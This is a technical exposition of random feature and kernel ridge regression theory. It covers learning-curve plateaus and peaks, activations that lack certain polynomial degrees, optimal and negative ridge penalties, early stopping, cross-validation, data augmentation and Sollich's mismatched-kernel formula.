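In simulations of ridgeless fits, averaged over 10 runs per setting, the error was still above zero when $n$ and $p$ were both near $d^3=125{,}000$. The error looked symmetric in $n$ and $p$ and peaked along the line $n=p$. For a given $n$, it was close to its best once $p$ exceeded $n$ by a factor of a small power of $n$.

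The advice to use somewhat more features than samples conflicts with an earlier result by Rudi and Rosasco, in which about $\sqrt n\log n$ features were enough. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to different assumptions about the target. The earlier result gives the error only up to a constant factor, for the worst target of bounded norm in a fixed function space. Mei and colleagues give the error for each individual target as $d$ grows along with $n$ and $p$.

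Even a function of one projection can need more than $d^4$ samples. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) reports a similar case, a cubic polynomial in only three coordinates, for which kernel ridge regression still has a large error at $n=d^2$. The kernel treats all directions alike, so the fit has to estimate the coefficients of every cubic function, though most of these coefficients are zero. Ghorbani and colleagues note that drawing the frozen weights from the relevant directions would help a great deal if those directions were known in advance.

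### Beyond the sphere

Mei and colleagues' general theorem replaces polynomial degree with the kernel's own weights. Write $\omega_i$ for the weight that the kernel gives to its function $e_i$, in decreasing order. With enough features, the fit learns the target's component along $e_m$ when

$$n\gg\frac{1}{\omega_m}\sum_{i>m}\omega_i .$$

On the sphere, each function of degree $k$ has a weight of order $d^{-k}$, and the weights of the unlearned functions add up to a constant, so learning the degree-$k$ functions requires $n\gg d^k$. When there are fewer features than samples, it requires $p\gg d^k$ instead.

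The proof requires that the $e_i$ are spread out, so that none of them gets most of its size from a few rare inputs. The kernel must also treat most inputs roughly alike, and there must be a gap between the weights of learned and unlearned functions. Mei and colleagues checked these conditions for inputs on the sphere and inputs whose coordinates are each $-1$ or $1$, and they removed the gap condition for kernel regression.

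*Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) discusses a formula by Misiakiewicz and Saeed that has the same form as the ridge formula of Loureiro and colleagues and appears to hold when $n$ is a power of $d$. The formula also assumes that the $e_i$ are spread out, which is hard to verify for many common kernels.

If some inputs vary much more than others, degree alone no longer determines what the model learns. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) studies inputs whose variances fall as a power law. With $n$ of order $d^\kappa$, the model cannot learn a term such as $x_ix_j$ if the product of the variances of $x_i$ and $x_j$ is below about $d^{-\kappa}$. Suppose the variances are proportional to $i^{-1/2}$ and add up to 1. The first coordinate then has a variance of about $1/(2\sqrt d)$, so learning its square takes a sample of order $d$. The last two coordinates have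 variances of about $1/(2d)$, so learning their product takes a sample of order $d^2$, as it does for inputs on the sphere.

### What happens at the steps

The theorems above describe the flat stretches between steps, which resemble the plateaus in Sollich's learning curves. Near a step, $n$ is comparable to the number of functions of the next degree, and the fit recovers only part of them. Wen and colleagues study ridge regression on all degree-2 polynomials with $n$ of order $d^2$ and noise-free quadratic labels. In this case, the fitted function is a multiple of the target plus an error unrelated to it.

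The unlearned higher degrees can greatly increase the error when the fit has about as many coefficients as samples. According to the review *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), the error of kernel regression in $d$ dimensions peaks near $n=d^k/k!$ samples for each whole number $k$. In 100 dimensions, the first three peaks would be near 100, 5,000 and 167,000 samples.

The test error of a random feature model also has the usual peak at $n=p$. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, derived exact limits of the test error when $n$ and $p$ grow as any powers of $d$, including at the steps. They found double descent at $n=p$ in all these regimes. Earlier theory had described it only for $n$ and $p$ proportional to $d$.

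*Random features and polynomial rules* (Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore, 2024) explains both kinds of peak with one equivalent model. If $p$ is of order $d^L$, the random feature model behaves like a polynomial of degree $L$ plus Gaussian noise. The noise represents the higher-degree part of each feature, and its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This extends Mei and Montanari's Gaussian replacement from linear functions to polynomials. The fit can use the noise term to match training labels, which produces the peak at $n=p$. An ordinary polynomial model lacks this term, so it has no peak at $n=p$.

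Their simulations used 30-dimensional Gaussian inputs, 10,000 features and the ELU activation, which equals $u$ for positive $u$ and $e^u-1$ for negative $u$. The student learned to classify inputs by the sign of a random polynomial. When the linear and quadratic parts each contributed half of the polynomial's variance, the error dropped around $n=d$ and again around $n=d^2$, then rose to a peak near $n=10{,}000$.

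When the polynomial was purely linear, the error fell at first but peaked around $n=d^2$. The student fitted quadratic terms that were not there until it had enough data. The labels had no noise, but a linear function cannot match a sign exactly. If the linear function is normally distributed, the best linear fit to its sign explains $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the sign's variance, and the other 36% acts as noise.

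This changes how many features are best. With 40 samples, the error was lowest with more features than samples, but with 200 or 400 samples it was lowest with fewer features than samples. The equivalent model comes from the non-rigorous replica method. It matched the simulations over several orders of magnitude in $n$ and $p$, except near $n=p$ in some cases, where it gave the right shape but not the right height.

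### Degrees that the features do not contain

Every step above requires that the activation contain the degree in question. To check this, expand the activation in Hermite polynomials, which are the polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under a standard normal variable $G$. The first few are $\mathrm{He}_0=1$, $\mathrm{He}_1=u$, $\mathrm{He}_2=u^2-1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3=u^3-3u$. The Hermite coefficients of the activation are

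$$\mu_k=\mathbb{E}\,\sigma(G)\,\mathrm{He}_k(G),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \sigma(u)=\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{\mu_k}{k!}\,\mathrm{He}_k(u).$$

The constants $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ from the previous section are the first two $\mu_k$. In high dimensions, the degree-$k$ part of each feature has variance $\mu_k^2/k!$. If $\mu_k=0$, no feature has a degree-$k$ part, and neither does any weighted sum of features. The target's degree-$k$ part $f_k$ is then uncorrelated with every feature, so all of its variance stays in the irreducible bias for every $p$ and $n$.

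| Activation | $\mu_0$ | $\mu_1$ | $\mu_2$ | $\mu_3$ | $\mu_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\max(u,0)$ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| ReLU with offset, $\max(u-0.5,0)$ | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.18 | −0.26 |
| ELU | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.26 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| $\sin u$ | 0 | 0.61 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 |
| $\cos u$ | 0.61 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |

ReLU's zeros come from the identity $\max(u,0)=\tfrac12u+\tfrac12|u|$. In any dimension, a weighted sum of ReLU features without offsets is therefore exactly a linear function plus an even function (one that takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$). It has no cubic part and no part of any higher odd degree. For the target $x_1^3$, such features can capture only the linear part, about 60% of the variance, however many are used.

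Sums of features with an odd activation, such as $\sin u$ or $\tanh u$, change sign when the input does, so they miss the constant and every even degree. On the earlier target $x+\tfrac12(x^2-1)$, these features leave an error of at least 0.5, the same floor as a straight line. The cosines without phases miss every odd degree instead.

Aguirre-López and colleagues tested the prediction for ReLU on a classification task where the label was the sign of a purely cubic polynomial, again with 10,000 features in 30 dimensions. Even with large samples, the ReLU student was wrong half the time, no better than guessing, while the ELU student learned the task.

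In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) proved the loss of the odd degrees and demonstrated it on the circle, where the functions of degree $k$ are the waves $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$. They froze 2,000 random ReLU units and fitted the second layer to 51 points from $\cos3\theta$. The fit passed through every point but was badly wrong between them, while the same method worked for $\cos4\theta$. An even wave can match an odd one at every data point. For example, $\cos48\theta$ takes the same values as $\cos3\theta$ on 51 evenly spaced points. A model with missing features can therefore have zero training error.

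### Restoring the missing degrees

The usual remedy is to add an offset inside the activation, so that a feature becomes $\sigma(\theta^\top x/\sqrt d-c)$. For ReLU, integrating by parts twice gives

$$\mu_k=\mathrm{He}_{k-2}(c)\,\frac{e^{-c^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\qquad (k\ge2).$$

At $c=0$ this coefficient is zero for every odd $k \ge 3$, while at $c=0.5$ the cubic coefficient is 0.18. Almost any offset restores every degree, but a few values remove one. At $c=1$, $\mathrm{He}_2(c)=0$, so degree 4 disappears in the high-dimensional limit. Drawing a different random offset for each feature avoids this problem. The random phases in Rahimi and Recht's cosine features have the same effect, since $\cos(u+b)=\cos b\cos u-\sin b\sin u$ contains both even and odd degrees.

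*On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) points out that an offset is equivalent to an extra input coordinate with a fixed value. The nonlinear part of the model must still take the same value at $(x,1)$ and $(-x,-1)$, but the data never include a point whose last coordinate is $-1$, so its values at $x$ and $-x$ can now differ. Basri and colleagues found that a network with an offset learns odd frequencies about as fast as even ones.

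Changing the activation also works, as the ELU student showed, and adding layers may work too. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) reports experiments in which deeper ReLU networks appeared able to learn any function even without offsets. Their second layer applies ReLU to a function that is neither even nor odd, which breaks the symmetry.

Like all irreducible bias, this loss also depends on the input distribution. The argument for ReLU assumes that inputs near $x$ and $-x$ both occur. Images with non-negative pixel values, scaled to the same length, never include both. On such data an even function can match any continuous target, so ReLU features without offsets have no irreducible bias.

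## What can regularisation do about missing features?

A penalty on the weights cannot lower the irreducible bias because, unlike an offset inside the activation, it does not change the set of functions a model can express. A good penalty can, however, considerably reduce the misspecification variance.

### The best penalty for independent features

Take the model with independent features again, where the fit sees $y=x^\top\beta+\delta$ and the disturbance $\delta$ has variance $V=(1-\kappa)S+\sigma^2$, the effective noise. Ridge regression treats each principal direction of the training inputs separately. Let $s$ be the eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ along one direction, $b$ the component of $\beta$ along it, and $t=n\lambda$. The fit multiplies the least-squares estimate of $b$ by $s/(s+t)$, which gives an average squared error of

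$$\frac{t^2b^2+sV}{(s+t)^2}.$$

The term with $t^2b^2$ is the signal lost to shrinkage, and the term with $sV$ is the effect of the disturbance. If the features are Gaussian, the principal directions point anywhere with equal probability, so $b^2$ averages $\kappa S/p$ along each of them. Substituting this and differentiating with respect to $t$ gives a derivative with the same sign as $t\,\kappa S/p-V$. The error is therefore lowest at $t=pV/(\kappa S)$, or

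$$\lambda^*=\frac pn\cdot\frac{V}{\kappa S}=\frac pn\cdot\frac{\text{effective noise}}{\text{captured signal}} .$$

The eigenvalue $s$ has dropped out, so one penalty is best for all directions at once.

Missing features raise the best penalty $\lambda^*$ both by increasing the effective noise and by reducing the captured signal. With a signal of 5 and label noise of 1, $\lambda^*$ is $0.2\,p/n$ if the model has every feature, $0.5\,p/n$ if it captures 80% of the signal, and $1.4\,p/n$ if it captures half.

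The error that remains follows from an extension of Montanari's argument. The data measure each weight with a noise variance of $(V+E)/n$, where $E$ is the total squared error of the weights, and the weight itself has a mean square of $\kappa S/p$. The best shrunken estimate of a quantity with mean square $A$, measured with noise variance $B$, has an error of $AB/(A+B)$. Adding up over the $p$ weights gives

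$$\frac1E=\frac1{\kappa S}+\frac{n}{p\,(V+E)} .$$

When $p<n$ and there is no penalty, the equation is the same but without the term $1/(\kappa S)$. With the penalty, that term keeps $E$ below $\kappa S$, so the test error, $(1-\kappa)S+E$, never exceeds $S$, the error of predicting zero. The equation also implies that $E$ falls whenever $n$ rises.

### The worked case with a penalty

The earlier example had a signal of 5, a captured share of 0.8, label noise of 1 and 100 features. The captured signal is then 4 and the effective noise 2, so $\lambda^*=0.5\,p/n$. The formulas of Hastie and colleagues give these errors:

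| Samples $n$ | Best $\lambda$ | Irreducible bias | Bias from shrinkage | Misspecification variance | Variance from label noise | Test error | Test error without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.32 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 4.49 | 4.70 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 2.41 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 3.83 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 | unbounded |
| 200 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.12 | 3.00 |
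| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.21 | 1.22 |

With the penalty, the peak at $p=n$ disappears and more data always help. At 200 samples the penalty cuts the misspecification variance from 1 to 0.35 but adds a shrinkage bias of 0.43. At 1,000 samples it can barely reduce the error, since most of what remains is irreducible bias.

The best $\lambda$ falls as $1/n$, so $n\lambda^*$, the weight of the penalty relative to the total squared error on the training set, stays at 50 throughout. The penalty acts like a fixed amount of data, so its influence shrinks as the dataset grows.

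The penalty only needs to be roughly right. Suppose someone knows the captured signal and the label noise but overlooks the missing features, and so uses half the best penalty. At 100 samples, the error is 3.15 instead of 3.00. With a penalty of 0.01, which is fifty times too small, the error is 10.2.

### How many features to use with a penalty

A penalty also changes the advice on the number of features. In the earlier case where the missing share shrinks as $(1+p/n)^{-a}$, the best ridgeless model often had several times more features than samples. With the best penalty at each size, the optimum moves close to $p=n$, exactly where the ridgeless fit is worst:

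| Exponent $a$ | Best $p/n$ with the best penalty | Its error | Lowest error without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.16 | 4.62 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.24 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.54 | 3.66 |

These figures again use signal 5 and noise 1. Hastie and colleagues found that the optimum gets closer to $p=n$ as the signal-to-noise ratio grows. They suggest using about as many features as samples when generating features and tuning a penalty.

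The advice depends on the features being independent. In their latent-space model, where every feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables, the error with the best penalty keeps falling as features are added. When features far outnumber samples, the best penalty tends to zero even with noisy labels, because the measurement noise in the features already acts as a ridge penalty. The nonlinear remainders of random features have the same effect.

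### The critical signal-to-noise ratio of random features

Random features have this built-in penalty, so adding an explicit penalty helps only if the built-in one is too weak. For a model with unlimited features and $n$ proportional to $d$, a short derivation gives the condition for this.

Leaving the constant aside, the matrix of similarities between training points in the equivalent Gaussian model is $\mu_1^2XX^\top/d+\mu_\star^2I$, where $X$ now holds the raw inputs. The explicit penalty adds $(n/d)\lambda$ to the diagonal. Dividing by $\mu_1^2/d$ turns the fit into ridge regression on the $d$ raw inputs with

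$$t=d\;\frac{\mu_\star^2+(n/d)\lambda}{\mu_1^2}.$$

The best $t$ for this regression is the number of inputs times effective noise over signal. The signal is the linear power $F_1^2$, and the effective noise is $F_\star^2+\tau^2$, the nonlinear part of the target plus the label noise. Write $\rho=F_1^2/(F_\star^2+\tau^2)$ for the signal-to-noise ratio and recall $\zeta^2=\mu_1^2/\mu_\star^2$. Setting $t=d/\rho$ gives

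$$\frac{\lambda^*}{\mu_\star^2}=\frac dn\Big(\frac{\zeta^2}{\rho}-1\Big).$$

The critical ratio is therefore $\rho_\star=\zeta^2$, or about 2.75 for ReLU. Below it, a positive penalty is best. Above it, the nonlinear remainders in the features already shrink the weights too much, and any positive penalty makes the error worse. Mei and Montanari plot both cases for a linear target with ten samples per input dimension. The lowest error occurs as $\lambda$ tends to zero at $\rho=5$, and at a positive $\lambda$ at $\rho=1/5$. Their preprint reverses the inequalities in the relevant proposition, but its text and proof match the direction given here, as does the discussion in the published article.

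The nonlinear part of the target counts as noise, so it can push a problem below the critical signal-to-noise ratio. For example, with ReLU features, three samples per input dimension, a linear target of power 1 and label noise of variance 0.2, the ratio is $1/0.2 = 5$ and no positive penalty helps. With the same label noise, adding a nonlinear part of variance 0.3 to the target lowers the ratio to $1/(0.2 + 0.3) = 2$, and the best penalty becomes $0.125\mu_\star^2$.

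In this example the penalty only lowers the error from 0.489 to 0.486, of which 0.3 is irreducible bias. Near the critical ratio, on either side, the built-in penalty is already close to the best one, so an explicit penalty changes little. The gain is larger when noise dominates. With $\rho=1/5$, a linear target of power 1 and ten samples per dimension, the best penalty lowers the error from 0.51 to 0.35.

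The critical ratio applies to models with many more features than samples. Near $p=n$, a positive penalty is best at any $\rho$ because the ridgeless error is unbounded. Mei and Montanari also find that the test error with the best penalty falls steadily as features are added. This matches the latent-space model rather than the model with independent features, since additional random features depend on the same $d$ inputs and do not dilute the signal.

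### Negative penalties

Above the critical ratio, the formula for $\lambda^*$ gives a negative value. In the example with $\rho=5$, it is $-0.15\mu_\star^2$, which lowers the error from 0.092 to 0.087. A negative penalty alone would reward large weights, but here it only removes the excess from the built-in penalty, and the total penalty is still positive.

The best explicit penalty can also be negative in plain linear regression. Suppose ten useful features with variance 1 capture a signal of 4, and the effective noise is 2. The best total penalty is $t=10\cdot2/4=5$. Now add a huge number of irrelevant features, each with a tiny variance, whose variances sum to 8. They act as a penalty of 8, so the best explicit penalty is $n\lambda=5-8=-3$. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives this rule, which subtracts the penalty supplied by the irrelevant features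 from the usual best penalty, and confirms in simulations that the result can be negative.

The more of the target a model misses, the more shrinkage it needs, so its built-in penalty is less likely to be excessive and a negative explicit penalty is less likely to help. If the ten features had captured the whole signal of 5, the effective noise would have been 1, the best total penalty 2, and the best explicit penalty $-6$.

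For the optimal penalty to be negative, the signal must lie mostly along directions in which the features vary strongly, and many weak directions must supply shrinkage. Kobak and colleagues (2020) showed in linear regression that the ridgeless fit can be optimal when the weights line up with the leading directions. They also found real datasets on which a negative penalty was best, as *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) notes. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, justified this theoretically when $p$ exceeds $n$. They expect the same in random feature regression, and show an example with two-layer networks in which a vanishing or negative penalty helps.

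There is a limit to how negative a penalty can be. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) note in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* that the ridge problem has a unique solution as long as $n\lambda > -\sigma_{\min}^2$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the feature matrix. When $p>n$, the training data also leave some directions unconstrained, and a negative penalty would reward unlimited weights along them. The fit must then be restricted to weighted sums of the training points' feature vectors, as in kernel ridge regression.

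### Stopping early

Many practitioners train with gradient descent and stop before it converges, instead of adding a penalty. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent learns the directions with the most variation first. If a direction has eigenvalue $s$ in $X^\top X/n$, training for a time $T$ recovers a share $1-e^{-sT}$ of the least-squares estimate, where ridge regression recovers $s/(s+\lambda)$. The two are close when $T=1/\lambda$, particularly for small $s$:

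| Eigenvalue $s$ | Share recovered with $\lambda=0.25$ | Share recovered by time $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.039 |

Directions with small $s$ cause the peak at $p=n$, so early stopping reduces the misspecification variance much as a penalty does. In the worked case, the suggested stopping time is about 2 with 100 samples, 4 with 200 and 20 with 1,000. Missing features raise the best $\lambda$ and so shorten the best training time.

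Early stopping cannot reproduce a negative penalty. With $\lambda<0$, the recovered share $s/(s+\lambda)$ is greater than 1, while the share recovered by gradient descent from zero approaches 1 from below. Gradient descent converges to the ridgeless fit, so one should train to convergence where a negative penalty would be best. Early stopping also cannot lower the irreducible bias.

### Choosing the penalty from data

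The formula for $\lambda^*$ requires the captured signal and the effective noise, which nobody knows in practice. The usual solution is cross-validation. In the leave-one-out version, one fits the model $n$ times, each time without one training point, and averages the squared errors on the points left out. A shortcut makes the repeated fits unnecessary:

$$\mathrm{CV}(\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{y_i-\hat f(x_i)}{1-H_{ii}}\right)^2,\qquad H=X(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top .$$

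The entry $H_{ii}$ measures how strongly the fit at point $i$ depends on that point's own label. Dividing the residual by $1-H_{ii}$ corrects for this dependence. In a ridgeless fit with $p>n$, both the residual and $1-H_{ii}$ are zero, but Hastie and colleagues derive a version of the formula that still works, including for kernels.

They prove that, with independent features and as $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion, the penalty chosen by cross-validation gives the same test error as the best penalty. The proof assumes no missing features, but missing features that are independent of the included ones act exactly like extra noise in the labels, so the argument carries over with $V$ in place of $\sigma^2$. Cross-validation therefore finds the stronger penalty that missing features require, even if nobody knows that features are missing.

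Cross-validation also cannot show that features are missing. With 200 samples in the worked case, the lowest cross-validation error is about 3.12, the sum of label noise of 1, irreducible bias of 1 and estimation error of 1.12. If the features are Gaussian, a model with no missing features, a signal of 4 and label noise of 2 would have the same cross-validation error at every penalty, because the observed data would have the same distribution in both cases. Its test error against the noiseless target would be 1.12 instead of 2.12.

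In both cases the cross-validation error settles at 2 as the sample grows. If adding features lowers that limit to 1.5, at least 0.5 of the original error was irreducible bias. If the limit doesn't change, either the error is all noise or the added features don't capture what the model is missing.

Timmermans and Alvarez avoid the search over penalties by estimating the noise and the weights from a preliminary fit. They then solve for the best penalty by iteration. In the notation used here, their equation is

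$$t=V\,\frac{\sum_j c_j}{\sum_j c_j\,b_j^2},\qquad c_j=\frac{s_j^2}{(s_j+t)^3},$$

where $b_j$ is the component of the weights along direction $j$ and $s_j$ is that direction's eigenvalue. If all the $b_j^2$ are equal, this reduces to $t=V/b^2$, the result derived above. If they are not, the best single penalty is a compromise, and it is smaller when the signal lies along the directions that count most.

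The method requires one extra ridge fit when $p<n$ and two otherwise. In simulations without missing features, it came close to the lowest possible error on new inputs across a wide range of sample sizes and noise levels. The proof that the iteration converges covers only low noise levels. The procedure also sometimes stops at a local optimum, though this changed the error by less than one part in 10,000.

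The noise estimate should still work when features are missing. For $p<n$, it is the mean squared residual divided by roughly $1-p/n$. With 200 samples in the worked case, the residuals of an unpenalised fit have a mean square of about 1, which gives an estimate of 2. This is the effective noise, which the penalty depends on, rather than the label noise of 1. However, the equation minimises error at the training inputs, where the best penalty is always positive. It will therefore miss any case where a negative penalty would be best for new inputs.

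### Data augmentation as a penalty

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as images with some of the pixels blanked out. It regularises the fit even when nobody adds a penalty. Suppose the copies are made by adding noise of variance $s^2$ to every feature, while the label stays the same. The squared error averaged over all possible copies is then

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(y_i-a^\top x_i\big)^2+s^2\|a\|^2 ,$$

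which is ridge regression with $\lambda=s^2$. In the worked case with 200 samples, noise of variance 0.25 has exactly the effect of the best penalty.

Other alterations give other penalties. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, show that augmentation adds a term $a^\top\Lambda a$ to the training loss, where $\Lambda$ is the average covariance of an example's features across its altered copies. This term penalises weights on features that change a lot under the alteration more than weights on stable features. For a model with no missing features and an alteration that is right on average, augmentation can beat an ordinary ridge penalty if it varies the directions that carry little signal and leaves the informative ones alone. Adding variation along the informative directions can raise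 the error.

Their main theorem also covers missing features, giving a formula for the test error when one frozen feature map generates the labels and the model uses another. As in the theory of Loureiro and colleagues, the mismatch affects the formula only through the covariances within and between the two sets of features. The theorem bounds the formula's error by a term of order $1/(\lambda^{9/2}\sqrt n)$. At a penalty of $\lambda=0.05$, the factor $1/\lambda^{9/2}$ is about 700,000, so the bound is uninformative at realistic sample sizes. The evidence for the formula at such sizes comes from the simulations, which it matches closely for penalties of 0.01 or more.

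The simulations used Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with variances that fell as $1/k$. The labels came from a random network with three hidden layers, plus noise of variance 0.5. The student was a smaller random network with two hidden layers and only its output weights trained. Each augmented copy kept an input coordinate with probability 0.2 and otherwise replaced it with noise. Even with so much of the input replaced, augmentation lowered the test error at every penalty between 0.01 and 1. At a penalty of 0.05, it reduced the variance and left the bias nearly unchanged, except at unrealistically strong settings.

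Morisset and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the student's features and the teacher's. This mismatch already biases the student, so the bias that augmentation adds is negligible by comparison. They conclude that such models may have little or no trade-off between bias and variance.

That conclusion needs a qualification. Their bias is the sum of the irreducible bias and the bias from shrinkage, which do not interact. A large irreducible part therefore makes an increase look small on a plot without making it any smaller. In the worked case at 200 samples, the best penalty raises the total bias from 1, all of it irreducible, to 1.43. If augmentation barely raised the bias in the simulations, it is more likely because it mostly shrank directions with little learnable signal. Where augmentation lowers the bias, it can only have lowered the reducible part.

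In a second experiment, the researchers removed the central 5 by 5 pixels of each MNIST digit and predicted them from the other 759 pixels by ridge regression. They tried added noise, random blanking and a mixture of the two. All three beat plain ridge regression when data were scarce, mainly by reducing the variance. The formula matched the measured errors almost exactly when the features were the raw pixels, but was less accurate near the peak when they used a nonlinear feature map. Plain ridge regression had a fixed penalty of 0.001 in this comparison, which may have been too weak and so may explain part of the other methods' advantage.

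The best penalty $\lambda$ shrinks as $1/n$, but practitioners usually keep the strength of augmentation fixed, so $\Lambda$ does not shrink as data accumulate. In the worked case, with the noise variance fixed at 0.25, each weight approaches $1/1.25$, or 80%, of its best value as $n$ grows. The error approaches 1.16, which is 0.16 above the irreducible bias. This excess disappears if the strength of the augmentation falls as the dataset grows.

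## What happens when no feature is missing but the features are weighted wrongly?

A kernel that gives positive weight to every feature in the target has no irreducible bias, however badly its weights match the target. Wrong weights do increase the number of samples needed to reach a given error, sometimes so much that the learning curve seems to have stopped falling.

### Sollich's formula

In 2001, Sollich calculated the learning curve of a student kernel whose weights differ from the teacher's. The teacher generates a random target $f=\sum_i b_ie_i$, where $b_i$ has mean zero and variance $\mu_i^*$. The student uses the same functions $e_i$ with its own weights $\mu_i$. The student is a Gaussian process with an assumed noise variance $\sigma_s^2$, which may differ from the true label noise variance $\sigma^2$. The assumed variance corresponds to the ridge penalty $\lambda$ through $\sigma_s^2=n\lambda$.

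Some algebra turns Sollich's formula into the ridge formula of Loureiro and colleagues with the irreducible bias set to zero. The same equation determines the threshold $S$, with $\lambda=\sigma_s^2/n$, and the fit again recovers a share $r_i=\mu_i/(\mu_i+S)$ of direction $i$. The average test error is

$$\frac{\sum_i\mu_i^*(1-r_i)^2+\sigma^2\,\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2}{1-\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

As $n$ grows with $\sigma_s^2$ fixed, $S$ shrinks toward zero, $r_i$ approaches 1 for every direction with $\mu_i>0$, and the error goes to zero. Only a missing feature, with $\mu_i=0$, would leave an error in this limit.

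Sollich derived the formula by following how the fit changes with each new example. The derivation replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, so the formula is an approximation, though it becomes exact in the high-dimensional case below. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to arbitrary teachers and gives the error along each direction separately. The total error it gives agrees with Sollich's when the labels have no noise.

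### Plateaus and repeated peaks

Sollich's first example has inputs with $d$ coordinates, each $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. The functions $e_i$ are products of coordinates, and the student learns them one degree at a time, as in the theorems for the sphere. Let $B$ be the number of functions of degree $L$, and let $F$ be the teacher's variance in all higher degrees. For large $d$, once $n$ is many times $B$ but still far below the number of functions of degree $L+1$, the error is approximately

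$$F+(F+\sigma^2)\frac Bn .$$

The student's weights do not appear in this expression, so any student with positive weights on all degrees approaches the same plateau $F$ at the same rate. The second term is again the formula for independent features, with the unlearned degrees acting as effective noise.

In Sollich's simulations, teacher and student both have Gaussian kernels, with length scale $\sqrt d$ for the teacher and $2\sqrt d$ for the student. For large $d$ the teacher's total variance is 1, and the formula gives error plateaus at 0.63, 0.26, 0.08 and 0.02. The plateau at 0.26 extends from sample sizes well above $d$ to sizes approaching $d^2/2$. Anyone whose largest sample falls in that range could easily mistake 0.26 for irreducible bias.

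The student's weights matter between plateaus, where $n$ is close to $B$. The fit then behaves like ridge regression on the $B$ functions of degree $L$, and its error depends on two noise ratios. The true ratio is $F+\sigma^2$ divided by the teacher's variance in degree $L$. The student's ratio is computed from the student's kernel weights and $\sigma_s^2$ instead, and it sets the strength of the penalty. If the student's ratio is much smaller than the true one, the penalty is too weak and the error peaks.

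In the example with $\sigma^2=1$ and $n=d$, the true ratio is 3.4. A student with $\sigma_s^2=10^{-4}$ has a ratio of 0.14 and an error of 1.5, which is worse than the 0.63 it would get by learning only the target's mean. With $\sigma_s^2=1$, the error is 0.57, even though the length scale is still wrong. The error of the student that assumes too little noise peaks again, at about 1.4, when $n$ equals the number of quadratic functions. A kernel with many degrees can produce arbitrarily many peaks. In simulations with only 10 dimensions, Sollich found up to three, and the formula closely predicted the curves.

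Poor tuning causes these peaks. Viering and Loog (2021) report in *The Shape of Learning Curves* that Sollich later set the student's length scale and noise level by evidence maximisation, which picks the settings that make the observed data most probable. The repeated peaks disappeared, and the error fell steadily with sample size.

### Power laws in one dimension

When the inputs are spread evenly over an interval, the functions $e_i$ are waves, and the faster a kernel's weights fall with frequency, the smoother its functions are. Suppose the student's weight on frequency $q$ falls as $q^{-m}$ and the teacher's as $q^{-m_*}$. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel $e^{-|x-x'|/l}$ has $m=2$, and its random functions are too rough to have a derivative. A kernel whose functions have one derivative has $m=4$. The Gaussian kernel's weights fall faster than any power of $q$, so its $m$ is effectively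 infinite.

With $\sigma_s^2$ held fixed and $n$ large, Sollich's formula gives an error of order

$$n^{-(m-1)/m}\ \text{ if } m<m_*,\qquad n^{-(m_*-1)/m}\ \text{ if } m>m_* .$$

The exponent is largest when $m=m_*$. For a teacher with $m_*=4$, the matched student's error falls as $n^{-3/4}$ and the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck student's as $n^{-1/2}$.

A Gaussian student learns the same teacher much more slowly. Its weight on frequency $q$ is proportional to $e^{-(2\pi lq)^2/2}$, and it can recover only waves whose weight exceeds roughly $\sigma_s^2/n$. The highest frequency it recovers therefore grows as $\sqrt{\ln n}$, and the error falls as $(\ln n)^{-3/2}$. Ignoring constants, halving the error reached at 1,000 samples takes about 58,000 samples, and halving it again takes about 36 million. Sollich's simulations are compatible with these predictions but cover too small a range of $n$ to measure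 the exponents.

A small $\sigma_s^2$ produces a plateau here too, with a height proportional to the true noise. If $\sigma_s^2$ is exactly zero, the error stays at the plateau however much data is added. With the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel, for example, the ridgeless prediction between two close training points is almost a straight line from one label to the other. At a fraction $u$ of the way across, the noise in the two labels adds a variance of $\big((1-u)^2+u^2\big)\sigma^2$, which averages to $\tfrac23\sigma^2$ over the gap. Denser data make the gaps shorter but leave this average unchanged. The plateau comes from fitting noisy labels exactly, so it is not irreducible bias, and a suitable penalty lowers the same kernel's error below it.

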